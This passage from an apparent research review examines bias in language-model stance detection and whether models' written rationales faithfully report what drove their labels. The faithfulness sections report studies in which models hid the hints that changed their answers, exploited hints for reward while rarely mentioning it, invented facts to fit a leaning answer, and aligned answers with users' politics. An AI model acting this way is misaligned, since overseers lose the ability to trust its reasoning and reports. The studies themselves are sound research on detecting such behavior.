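The views of other participants in a conversation can also act as a cue. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, studied this with much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus). They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, and removed the last message of one user in each. A model then predicted that user's stance toward the AI model under discussion. The team then had another model rewrite the last message from someone else, leaving the user's own words unchanged, and repeated the prediction.

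GPT-5.2's predictions for the original conversations averaged 0.179, with negative scored as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1. Paraphrasing the other person's message changed the average by only −0.007. Adding new arguments in favor of the AI model raised it by 0.080, and replacing the message with a persuasive meme raised it by 0.088. The paper reports these last two shifts as 44.8% and 49.3%, relative to the low starting average. A shift of 0.080 equals moving 8 users in 100 by one step, such as from neutral to positive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions shifted about as much as GPT-5.2's, while Qwen3.5-Plus's shifted more than twice as much. In a repetition with 1,200 conversations on nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and the SpaceX stock offering, new arguments raised the average by 0.061.

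The prompt asked the models to predict the user's stance after the conversation and to consider how other people's arguments might influence it, so these shifts should not be counted as invented stances. Good arguments sometimes persuade people, and a model that never changed its prediction would not be following its instructions. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the shifts with real changes of opinion, and they don't claim that the shifts are realistic. When they checked the original predictions, they used a language model's reading of the full conversation as the correct answer, and the predictions matched it 77.6% of the time.

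An analyst who wants to know what a user has said needs a different prompt, one that tells the model to rely only on the user's own statements. The paper includes such a prompt, but the team used it only on the original conversations. Running it on the rewritten ones would show whether a model still attributes one person's opinion to another when told not to.

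## The model's own preference about the target

Tone, party names and background text are all in the model's input. The remaining possible cause is the model's own preference about the target. A model that would endorse legal abortion when asked for an opinion might also label too many of other people's tweets as supporting it. Li and colleagues call this target preference bias and use it to explain the circumcision tweet.

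The term combines an observation, that a model chooses certain labels for a certain target too often, with an explanation, that the model has a view about the target. Having a view here means only that the model tends to endorse one side when asked. If the explanation is right, the model's errors should lean toward the side it endorses, and changing what it endorses should change the errors.

### Recall by target

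Li and colleagues looked for the bias by calculating RStd, the spread of recall across the stance labels, for each target. (Bias-TPB is the average of these figures.) With a plain prompt, they got these results:

| Target | Dataset | GPT-3.5-Turbo | LLaMA-2-70b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | SemEval-2016 | 28.68 | 11.59 |
| Feminist movement | SemEval-2016 | 24.21 | 24.41 |
| Legalization of abortion | SemEval-2016 | 26.98 | 6.84 |
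| Atheism | SemEval-2016 | 5.81 | 15.12 |
| Climate change is a real concern | SemEval-2016 | 27.52 | 29.98 |
| Joe Biden | P-Stance | 0.53 | 2.69 |
| Bernie Sanders | P-Stance | 4.82 | 8.79 |
| Donald Trump | P-Stance | 10.94 | 15.79 |

On P-Stance, the gap between a model's recall for support and its recall for opposition is twice the RStd. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap was 1 point for Biden and 22 points for Trump. LLaMA-2's was 5 points for Biden and 32 points for Trump.

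Li and colleagues report a relatively large preference bias on controversial targets such as abortion, the feminist movement, Trump and Clinton. This pattern fits the GPT-3.5-Turbo results reasonably well. But LLaMA-2's lowest SemEval figures are for abortion and Clinton, and its highest is for climate change, which has at most 26 tweets labeled "against". With so few of these tweets, chance could easily explain why climate change ranks above the feminist movement, although chance alone would rarely produce an RStd of 29.98.

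RStd also doesn't show which side a model leans toward. The result for Biden doesn't fit the hypothesis well either. Political tests usually place chatbots left of center, and a model that generally favors Democrats should find too much support for Biden as well as too little for Trump, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's recalls for Biden were practically equal.

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models not to include their "inherent attitude towards the target". RStd for Trump rose slightly, to 11.39 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 15.96 for LLaMA-2. Either no such attitude was affecting the models' answers, or the prompt didn't remove its effect.

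### Explanations that need no preference

Suppose that 22% of the tweets supporting Trump and 22% of those opposing him are too ambiguous for a model to classify, and that it gets the rest right. If it labels all the ambiguous ones "against", its recall is 100% for against and 78% for favor, the same gap as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The model might do this because it is biased against Trump, or because it has learned that most tweets about him are hostile, which would make "against" the better guess. We can't tell which from the recalls alone.

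On climate change, tweets in favor far outnumber tweets against, so a model that guesses the usual stance will overuse "favor", and so will a model that takes climate change seriously. Clinton is a better test because most SemEval tweets about her are hostile. A model that leans toward her should overuse "favor", while a model that guesses the usual stance should overuse "against". GPT-3.5-Turbo's RStd of 28.68 is compatible with either cause.

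One side of a debate can also be harder to classify than the other. If Trump's supporters often defend him by insulting his critics, as in the "put a sock in it" tweet, mistakes about tone will lower recall for support of Trump and be counted as target preference bias.

A general reluctance to choose a side has a similar effect. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, on tweets about abortion. Human labels marked 67.5% of the tweets as opposing its legalization. Zephyr labeled 27.9% as opposed, and the other two labeled 43.9%. The models' labels shifted toward "none", whereas they should have shifted toward "favor" if the models had read support for legal abortion into the tweets. The paper calls this neutrality bias and reports it for all four prompts tested. The bias lowers recall for "against" and can raise RStd even in a model with no leaning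 on abortion.

### Accuracy on left-wing and right-wing statements

In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) compared how accurately models label left-wing and right-wing stances. They used the SemEval tweets, another set of tweets about candidates in the 2016 US election, and BASIL, which contains news articles labeled for political bias. Support for Clinton counted as left-wing, for example, and support for Trump as right-wing. That gave them 1,499 left-wing and 2,606 right-wing items, which they ran through GPT-3.5 and seven open models with four prompts.

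The gaps were large. With a prompt that named the target, the models' average F1 on the SemEval tweets was about 0.77 for one side and 0.48 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which side scored higher. The table's heading indicates left-wing tweets, while the text and a figure indicate right-wing ones. For the election tweets, the table indicates right-wing tweets and the text indicates left-wing ones. The table and text agree only for BASIL, where the models did better on left-wing items.

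Even if the direction were settled, the SemEval result would be hard to interpret, because every right-wing item has the gold label "against" and every left-wing item has "favor". A model that answered "favor" too often would do better on the left-wing items even if it had no political leaning. The election tweets are a fairer test because each side includes both labels. Support for Clinton and opposition to Trump count as left-wing, and the reverse as right-wing.

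Whichever version of the directions is correct, the SemEval and election tweets show opposite biases. That is hard to reconcile with a stable preference for one side, especially since Clinton is a target in both datasets. The models also didn't differ significantly from one another, and Ng and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the data. Prompting the models to assess each statement's political bias first did not remove the gap.

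Some of the examples look more like confusion than political bias. One SemEval tweet is a prayer to "Papa God" for more patience, and the target is atheism. Falcon-7B, UL2 and Llama-2-7B all labeled it "for". It's unlikely that a preference for atheism led all three models to misread a prayer. They may have labeled the tweet's stance toward God instead of its stance toward atheism. Over a whole dataset, such mistakes would look like a preference for atheism.

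### Changing only the name

A name swap avoids most of these problems by keeping the text fixed and changing only the target's name. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news outlets. They chose equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences in which any of the politicians could plausibly appear, and prepared a male and a female version of each. Seven models then labeled the sentiment toward the named politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million answers.

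In one of the sentences, someone has limited means but helped to solve a conflict. The right label is the same whoever that person is, so any variation between names is an error. Elbouanani and colleagues measure the variation with entropy. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names for which a model answers positive, neutral and negative, the entropy of that sentence is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

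where a label that the model never uses contributes zero. The inconsistency score is the average of H over all sentences. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) The table shows three hypothetical sentences with eight names each.

| Sentence | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 names | 2 names | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 4 names | 2 names | 2 names | 1.50 |

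The inconsistency score for this example is 0.77 out of a maximum of 1.58. Like RStd, entropy doesn't show the direction of a bias. Sentence B scores 0.81 whether the two neutral answers go to left-wing politicians, right-wing politicians or one of each. A model that gives every name the same label scores 0, the best possible score, even if that label is wrong.

All 42 combinations of model and language had some inconsistency. To find its direction, the team averaged the sentiment labels for politicians of each political alignment. Politicians on the left, center-left and center got more positive labels, and those on the right and far right got more negative ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It was also stronger in Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B than in the smaller Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B. Of the two Llama models, only the larger had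 a significant bias against the far right in Arabic.

As a control, the team replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, so it depends on what the models have learned about the politicians. (Women's names still got slightly more positive labels than men's.)

This is the best evidence so far that a target's identity can change a model's reading of a fixed text. Difficulty and labeling errors can't explain the change, because every politician appears in the same sentences. But a preference is not the only possible explanation. News coverage of far-right politicians may be more negative on average, and a model that has learned this could use the name to guess the stance of an ambiguous sentence. It would then make the same mistake because of what it expects from journalists, even if it had no view about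 the politicians.

The experiment also measured sentiment toward a target, which is close to stance but not identical. A reporter can describe a politician's illness with sympathy without taking a position on the politician. Elbouanani and colleagues list stance detection among the tasks that still need testing. The models they tested date from around 2024.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by swapping countries instead of politicians. In each scenario, one country violates international law against another, and a second version exchanges the two countries' names. Seven open-weight models classified the violation, rated its severity, and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each model had treated the two versions. Differences were larger for countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than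 for fictional or uncontested pairs. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

The control pairs matter because models are inconsistent even when politics isn't involved. Abboud and colleagues found substantial differences when they reworded only a prompt's opening sentence, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. Larger models weren't always worse. On the contested pairs, GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.87 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 4.53.

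### Assuming that other people agree

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If a language model similarly overestimates how common its own view of a target is, it could be biased toward labeling an ambiguous text as sharing that view.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, repeated a 1977 experiment with four models. Each model played 40 student characters, half Korean and half American, in four everyday situations with two options. The original participants chose an option and then estimated how many people would make the same choice. The models' choices were too one-sided for a comparison. GPT-4, for example, chose to write a term paper alone in all 40 roles. Choi and colleagues therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked for the estimate.

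Each figure in the table is the support for an option as estimated by those who chose it or were assigned it, minus the support estimated by those with the other option, in percentage points. The human figures come from the 1977 study.

| Situation | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
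| Sign a form at a supermarket or refuse | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay a traffic fine or contest it | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against space research | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

Twelve of the models' 16 differences were statistically significant, but most were smaller than the human ones, and they varied widely between situations. They also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice in the supermarket story, Claude's difference went from 25.5 to −29.5. Because the prompt supplied the choice, the experiment shows that models generalize from a choice they are given, but not that they generalize from views acquired in training.

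Even a real effect of this size would change few labels. In the space research story, GPT-4 estimated 60% support when assigned a vote in favor and 40% when assigned a vote against. If it started from these estimates when judging a text, the initial odds of favor to against would be 3 to 2 in the first case and 2 to 3 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the label would differ only if neither side was more than 1.5 times as likely as the other to write the text. A text with a clear stance would get the same label either way, but a text that takes no side would get different labels unless the model answered "neutral".

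### Models' political preferences in 2026

Several recent studies have measured what models endorse when asked. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of instruction wording, language and answer format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but all three factors changed the results considerably.

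A single run of such a test can be misleading. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model always picking the first option would score 4.36 out of 10 toward authoritarian, just because of how the questions are arranged. They canceled this effect by reversing the order of the options and their letters. Random answers then score exactly in the center, where the smallest models also tended to score. Those models may look moderate only because their answers barely depend on the questions.

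This complicates the common finding that larger models lean further left. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that finding for the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares voters with parties. Llama 3 70B agreed more with left-leaning parties and less with right-leaning ones than Llama 3 8B did. Some of that difference may arise because the larger model understands the statements better, and large models' stronger leaning in the name swaps could have a similar cause.

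Tests using real parliamentary motions give broadly similar results. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The models, mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, voted most like left-wing and center-left parties in all three countries. Rewording the prompt changed individual votes, especially in the smaller models, but not the overall pattern. When the prompt attributed a motion to a right-wing party, most models became less likely to support it. GPT-4o mini did this consistently in all three parliaments.

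Stance detection always concerns a particular target, and a left-right score is little help in predicting a model's position on one. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, 24 contested questions. The models nearly always took a side, though many of the questions left little room for neutrality. In 118 of the 216 model-question pairs, the model's position stayed the same under every change of prompt. Grok-3-mini changed its answer on five questions and Mistral-7B on 19.

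Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect. On disputes between countries, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Earlier, *Large Means Left* had found that Llama 2's agreement with German parties changed by about 6 points on average between German and English. The presumed questioner matters too. Abboud and colleagues cite Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), who found that models tend to align their answers with the user's political background. The view a model states in a test may therefore differ from the one an analyst's prompt brings out.

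The most relevant new dataset is WorldPOLL (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Side Are You On?*), which contains 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Nine models identified the stance of each post, then gave their own stance toward it. Most models supported posts by Ukrainian politicians and opposed those by Russia's ruling party. Osman and colleagues repeated this with seven prompts and dropped posts on which a model's answers conflicted. For two of the prompts, a second model inferred the stance from the first model's written reply or comment. People checked 70 of these inferences and found 59 correct.

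WorldPOLL records both the stance a model attributes to a post and whether the model agrees with the post. With human stance labels for the same posts, researchers could check whether the model's errors tend toward its own stance.

### Changing the view to see whether the labels follow

A full test of the hypothesis has three steps:

1. Measure the model's stated view on each target, using many prompts and the language of the texts.
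2. Give the model neutral texts that discuss the target, and check whether its errors lean toward the side it endorses.
3. Change the stated view, by training or with a persona, and label the same texts again.

Suppose a model endorses a policy and labels 100 of 400 neutral texts about it "favor" and 40 "against", a lean of 15 percentage points toward "favor". If training reverses the model's view and the lean also reverses, the view probably contributed to the errors. If the lean stays the same, learned base rates or something in the texts more likely caused it.

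No published study appears to have taken all three steps with stance labels, but some have tried the third on related tasks. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of RoBERTa on left-wing or right-wing news and Reddit posts. The left-leaning versions became better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones at detecting it against white people and men. The left-leaning versions also flagged more misinformation from right-wing media and less from CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning ones did the opposite.

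The labels clearly followed the training, but the training changed more than the model's views. A model trained on a lot of left-wing news also learns more about the groups that such news covers and the insults that people use against them. That knowledge alone could improve its detection of hate speech against those groups.

Giving a model a persona changes the view it states without further training, but the effects on its labels have been small. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found that political personas barely changed which content models labeled hateful, even when the prompts emphasized the politics. Debevc and colleagues also found that personas had modest effects on hate speech labels, smaller than the effects of model size or the group under attack. In a second task, classifying sentiment toward a topic, agreement was highest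 with no persona or a centrist one, so partisan personas had some effect on the labels.

These results count against a strong version of the hypothesis, but a persona may not actually change the model's view. Debevc and colleagues found that larger models separated the personas more clearly than smaller ones, and that the authoritarian-left persona failed to make most models more authoritarian. If a persona does change the labels, the model may be labeling texts the way it expects a partisan would, which reveals little about its behavior without the persona.

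Training can change a model's preference without role-play. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on left-wing writing and another on right-wing writing. The right-wing training set had 31,848 snippets from sources such as *National Review* and the philosopher Roger Scruton. Each copy moved in the intended direction on all four political tests Rozado used. Having two such models label the same neutral tweets would directly test whether the labels shift with the model's preference. To limit the problem with Feng and colleagues' design, the training material should state opinions on the target without resembling the texts to be labeled.

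The test should also include targets that the training isn't meant to affect, since a general drop in accuracy could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model's leaning. These targets should be unrelated to politics, because views on different political topics may be connected inside a model. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes neurons that affect political stance in general from neurons specific to one topic.

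Researchers could run an easier first check on existing models whose answers express opposite views. Alali and colleagues asked five questions about China's policies on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. DeepSeek's answers all supported the Chinese government's position, and GPT-5's all supported the opposing one. Researchers could give both models the same neutral posts about these policies and compare how often each one answers "favor". The posts couldn't explain a higher rate for DeepSeek, but the two models might have learned different base rates from their training data.

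## The rationale a model gives for its label

Testing a model for a preference takes many labels, and usually a second model or a second version of the texts. Reading the model's rationale is much easier, and for a single label it may be all an analyst has. People treat a rationale both as an argument that the label is right and as a report of how the model reached it. Anyone can check the argument against the text, but checking the report takes more than reading the rationale.

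Researchers call a rationale faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. A convincing rationale isn't necessarily faithful, because a model can produce a good argument that played no part in choosing the label. A bad argument can be faithful if it accurately describes the bad reasoning that led to the label.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as showing how the model works internally. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4o classified 217 of them as relying on this interpretation for a central claim. Li and colleagues came close to the same interpretation when they attributed wrong labels on controversial topics to the models' preferences.

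### Before or after the label

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the label comes first, the explanation can't have caused it. Instead, the model writes an explanation that fits the label.

Barez and colleagues describe an example in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers found that the model combined ordinary addition with a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out the stored pattern.

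Chain-of-thought prompts ask for the reasoning first because reasoning that comes before the label can influence it. Li and colleagues' prompt with solved examples required the reasoning and then the stance. The faulty rationales in their appendix probably come from this prompt, since their plain prompt asked only for a label.

But a model may lean toward a label before it starts writing its reasoning, and that leaning can affect which words it quotes and how it interprets them. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backward from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

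Li and colleagues created the solved examples in their prompt in a similar way, by giving GPT-4 four texts with their gold labels and having it write the reasoning. The tested models were therefore imitating arguments written to reach a known answer.

### Three rationales that go wrong at different steps

In the circumcision case, the model invented a premise about the author. Li and colleagues print three other rationales that contain errors. One has an error in the evidence, another in the link from the evidence to the target, and the third in the conclusion.

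In the first example, the target is Joe Biden, and the tweet's author asks whether any Republican isn't "as dumb as dirt". The model correctly describes the author's low opinion of Republicans' intelligence, but then cites "the mention of Joe Biden in the context of criticizing Republicans" as a sign that the author is critical of Biden. The tweet as printed doesn't mention Biden. His name was in the question about the target, and perhaps in one of the solved examples, so the model may have treated text from elsewhere in the prompt as part of the tweet.

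A word search is enough to find this mistake. Even if the text did mention Biden, the inference would fail, because someone who names him while insulting Republicans is more likely to support him.

The second case is the sarcastic tweet about a female sports star, with the feminist movement as the target. The model's rationale is that the tweet "implies a negative view towards this unequal treatment", so its author is probably favorable to the movement. This rationale overlooks the word "too" at the end of the tweet's sentence. The joke is that the police bury accusations against male stars, so burying one against a woman is equal treatment.

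Even if the model's reading of the tweet is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. It relies on the unstated premise that anyone who objects to a case of unequal treatment supports the feminist movement. Plenty of people who dislike the movement would object to a police cover-up. The word "likely" makes the model's conclusion sound cautious but doesn't justify the premise.

The third case is a newspaper comment from VAST with gun control as the target. The commenter says yes to the military and police, because they are sworn and trained to uphold the law, and adds, "The rest is an ego trip." The comment as printed never mentions guns, but given that target, it's fair to infer that the commenter wants only soldiers and police to have them. The gold label is "favor".

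The model's rationale correctly describes the commenter as accepting guns for the military and police and criticizing their use by others, but it wrongly concludes that the comment is against gun control. The model may have turned criticism of guns into "against" without accounting for the target, which was the control of guns. "Against" would have been correct if the target had been "private gun ownership". The model may instead have generalized from the first sentence of its rationale, which describes the commenter as opposed to gun control in the military and police.

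Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found the same kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer in models that answer questions about images. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer to the camera. They call this inconsistent reasoning and suggest treating it as a warning sign, because it often appeared when a misleading cue had influenced the answer.

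A model can also read the evidence correctly but still choose a side when the correct label is neutral. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, asked language models to check claims against evidence and let them answer that the evidence was conflicting. On 150 claims where that was the gold label, four recent models still answered "supports" or "refutes" in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu later asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. The two models that passed the validity checks for this test recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

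Models chose a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it was conflicting. Insufficient evidence is closer to a text that takes no stance. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the models' verdicts on those items may have been defensible.

### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

In most experiments on faithfulness, researchers add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the addition.

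Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

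Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do better but still often omit what influenced their answers. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a separate test, models learned during training to exploit hints for a reward, and they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

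Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking. An analyst who saves only the final answer loses most of these acknowledgments.

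The exact rates depend on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

#### An omission may not be a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out, but what it includes may still be true.

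One study tested three small models with three kinds of hints, and in at least 80% of cases the reasoning didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer. Replacing this reasoning with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases for one model. The reasoning had therefore contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

Something similar could happen with stance. Suppose an angry tone leads a model to quote only the harshest words in a tweet, and the model then infers the label "against" from those words. The reasoning does produce the label, and each sentence may be accurate, but nothing in the rationale shows that tone determined which words the model quoted.

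Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Further attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting. These results support their point that some omissions happen by chance, but an analyst with only one rationale can't tell whether it is complete.

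#### Tests closer to stance

Multiple-choice questions have a right answer, and prompts rarely contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar behavior without such hints. Models sometimes changed the facts they gave between versions of a question, in a way that supported the answer they already leaned toward. The model could have invented the mention of Biden in the same way, as evidence to suit its label.

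Judgments of quality are more like stance because they depend on interpretation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts before giving a reason. The researchers labeled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels.

GPT-4o picked the first of two factual explanations 30 percentage points more often when that explanation had the newer date. With creative writing, the difference was 16 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in either task. The dates influenced Qwen3-235B about equally in both tasks, by 32 and 29 points, but it mentioned them in 57% of its reasons for the factual texts and only 5% for the creative ones. Dates shifted the choices of at least five of the six models less on creative writing, although the paper concludes that creative writing amplifies such biases. The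 more reliable finding is that dates can influence a model's choice without the model mentioning them. Each test used only 100 pairs of texts.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also found that models judging summaries often adjusted their explanations to fit misleading labels. It doesn't report confidence intervals.

The closest parallel to swapping a party name is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026). They had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, changing one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant with a minority religion instead of a majority one.

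In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, the model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one case and said that creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Some of those decisions probably changed by chance, and in those cases there was no influence of religion to cite. Arcuschin and colleagues also excluded any attribute that a model cited in more than 30% of such responses, so their results don't show how often reasoning is incomplete in general.

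None of these experiments used stance labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged obvious cues, such as a suggested answer, more often than subtle ones, such as the order of the options. If this result carries over to stance labels, a model might mention a party name but not a tweet's tone. The model's own preference would be even harder to detect, because it isn't in the prompt.

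### What a reader can learn from one rationale

A rationale is still worth reading, because readers can see some faults without knowing how the model works. They can search the text for every quotation and person the rationale mentions, write out any premise needed to connect the evidence to the target, and check that the reasoning supports the chosen label rather than the opposite one. These checks would have caught the mistakes about Biden, the sports star and gun control. They can show that a model hasn't justified its label, but not that the label is wrong, since a model can give a bad reason for a correct answer.

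A reader learns less from a rationale with no visible fault. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the ambiguous example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." If a left-wing party's name is attached, a model could label the sentence "favor" on the grounds that "take care of" expresses concern for immigrants. If a right-wing party's name is attached, it could label the sentence "against" on the grounds that "the situation" treats immigrants as a problem. Both rationales quote the sentence accurately and neither mentions the party, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the party name had determined the label. A model's preference about immigration could determine the label in the same way.

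The reverse mistake is to assume that a factor mattered because the model mentioned it. For one attribute related to race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the applicant's likely background in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok often added that such details were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models, but calling a detail irrelevant doesn't show that it had no effect.

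### What asking for reasoning did to stance bias

When a model writes out its reasoning, its labels can change, whether or not the reasoning describes what caused them. Li and colleagues compared their plain prompt with one that contained four solved examples, two other wordings of that second prompt, and a method that generates several chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote. The table shows the results on the SemEval tweets. Bias-TPB is the average spread of recall within each target, and Bias-SSC is the average spread within each tone group.

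| Prompt | LLaMA-2 Bias-TPB | GPT-3.5 Bias-TPB | LLaMA-2 Bias-SSC | GPT-3.5 Bias-SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, label only | 17.59 | 22.64 | 17.80 | 27.13 |
| Solved examples, first wording | 27.56 | 13.47 | 27.52 | 18.08 |
| Solved examples, second wording | 23.75 | 15.88 | 26.92 | 22.22 |
| Solved examples, third wording | 18.14 | 25.88 | 19.45 | 26.35 |
| Majority vote over several chains | 27.18 | 16.03 | 33.67 | 21.42 |

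With the first wording, the examples made LLaMA-2's recalls much more uneven and GPT-3.5's much more even. The spread of LLaMA-2's recalls grew on all five targets, for example from 11.59 to 28.36 for Hillary Clinton. It grew most on negative tweets, from 7.56 to 28.54. GPT-3.5's spread shrank on every target except atheism, where it had been low because the model did poorly on all the labels.

The opposite effects nearly disappear with the third wording. LLaMA-2's Bias-TPB is about the same as with the plain prompt, and GPT-3.5's is higher. The third wording presents the stances as lettered options, and models are often biased toward certain letters or positions, which may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues tried only one wording of the plain prompt, so it's unclear how much its results would vary with wording.

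The comparison also combines two changes to the prompt, a request for reasoning and four labeled texts. A model may copy the mix of labels in those texts or learn from them how the annotators used "neutral". Testing a prompt with the same texts and labels but no explanations would separate these effects from that of the reasoning.

On P-Stance, the solved examples increased Bias-TPB for both models, from 9.09 to 11.57 for LLaMA-2 and from 5.43 to 6.61 for GPT-3.5. The majority vote didn't reliably help either. Voting removes mistakes that vary between chains, but not a bias they all share.

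#### Later models

Better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less bias. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) notes that reasoning-based prompts did best in Ng and colleagues' comparison of stance prompts. The gap between left-wing and right-wing texts remained in that comparison.

In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) looked more directly at which mistakes reasoning fixes. They scored stance examples for difficulty, based on features such as whether the text names the target and how much background knowledge it requires. They then tried 15 methods, including step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, retrieval and debates between models, on 187 of the hardest SemEval tweets.

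The methods often replaced one error with another. Prompts that asked for indirect inference reduced wrong neutral labels but produced more invented stances, while prompts that asked for caution did the opposite. GPT-4o overused "against" less often than GPT-4o-mini on easy texts, but it answered "neutral" even more often on hard ones. The exact rates may be unreliable, because the paper's table of results by difficulty lists at least 1,667 tweets, while the test set has only 1,249. GPT-4o-mini also assigned the difficulty scores, which the team checked against scores from two other models but not against human ratings.

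Whether a neutral answer to a hard text is a mistake depends on the dataset. Niu and Zhang found that difficult SemEval tweets often contain an implicit stance, whereas many difficult VAST examples really are neutral. A cautious prompt could therefore improve the labels on VAST but worsen them on SemEval.

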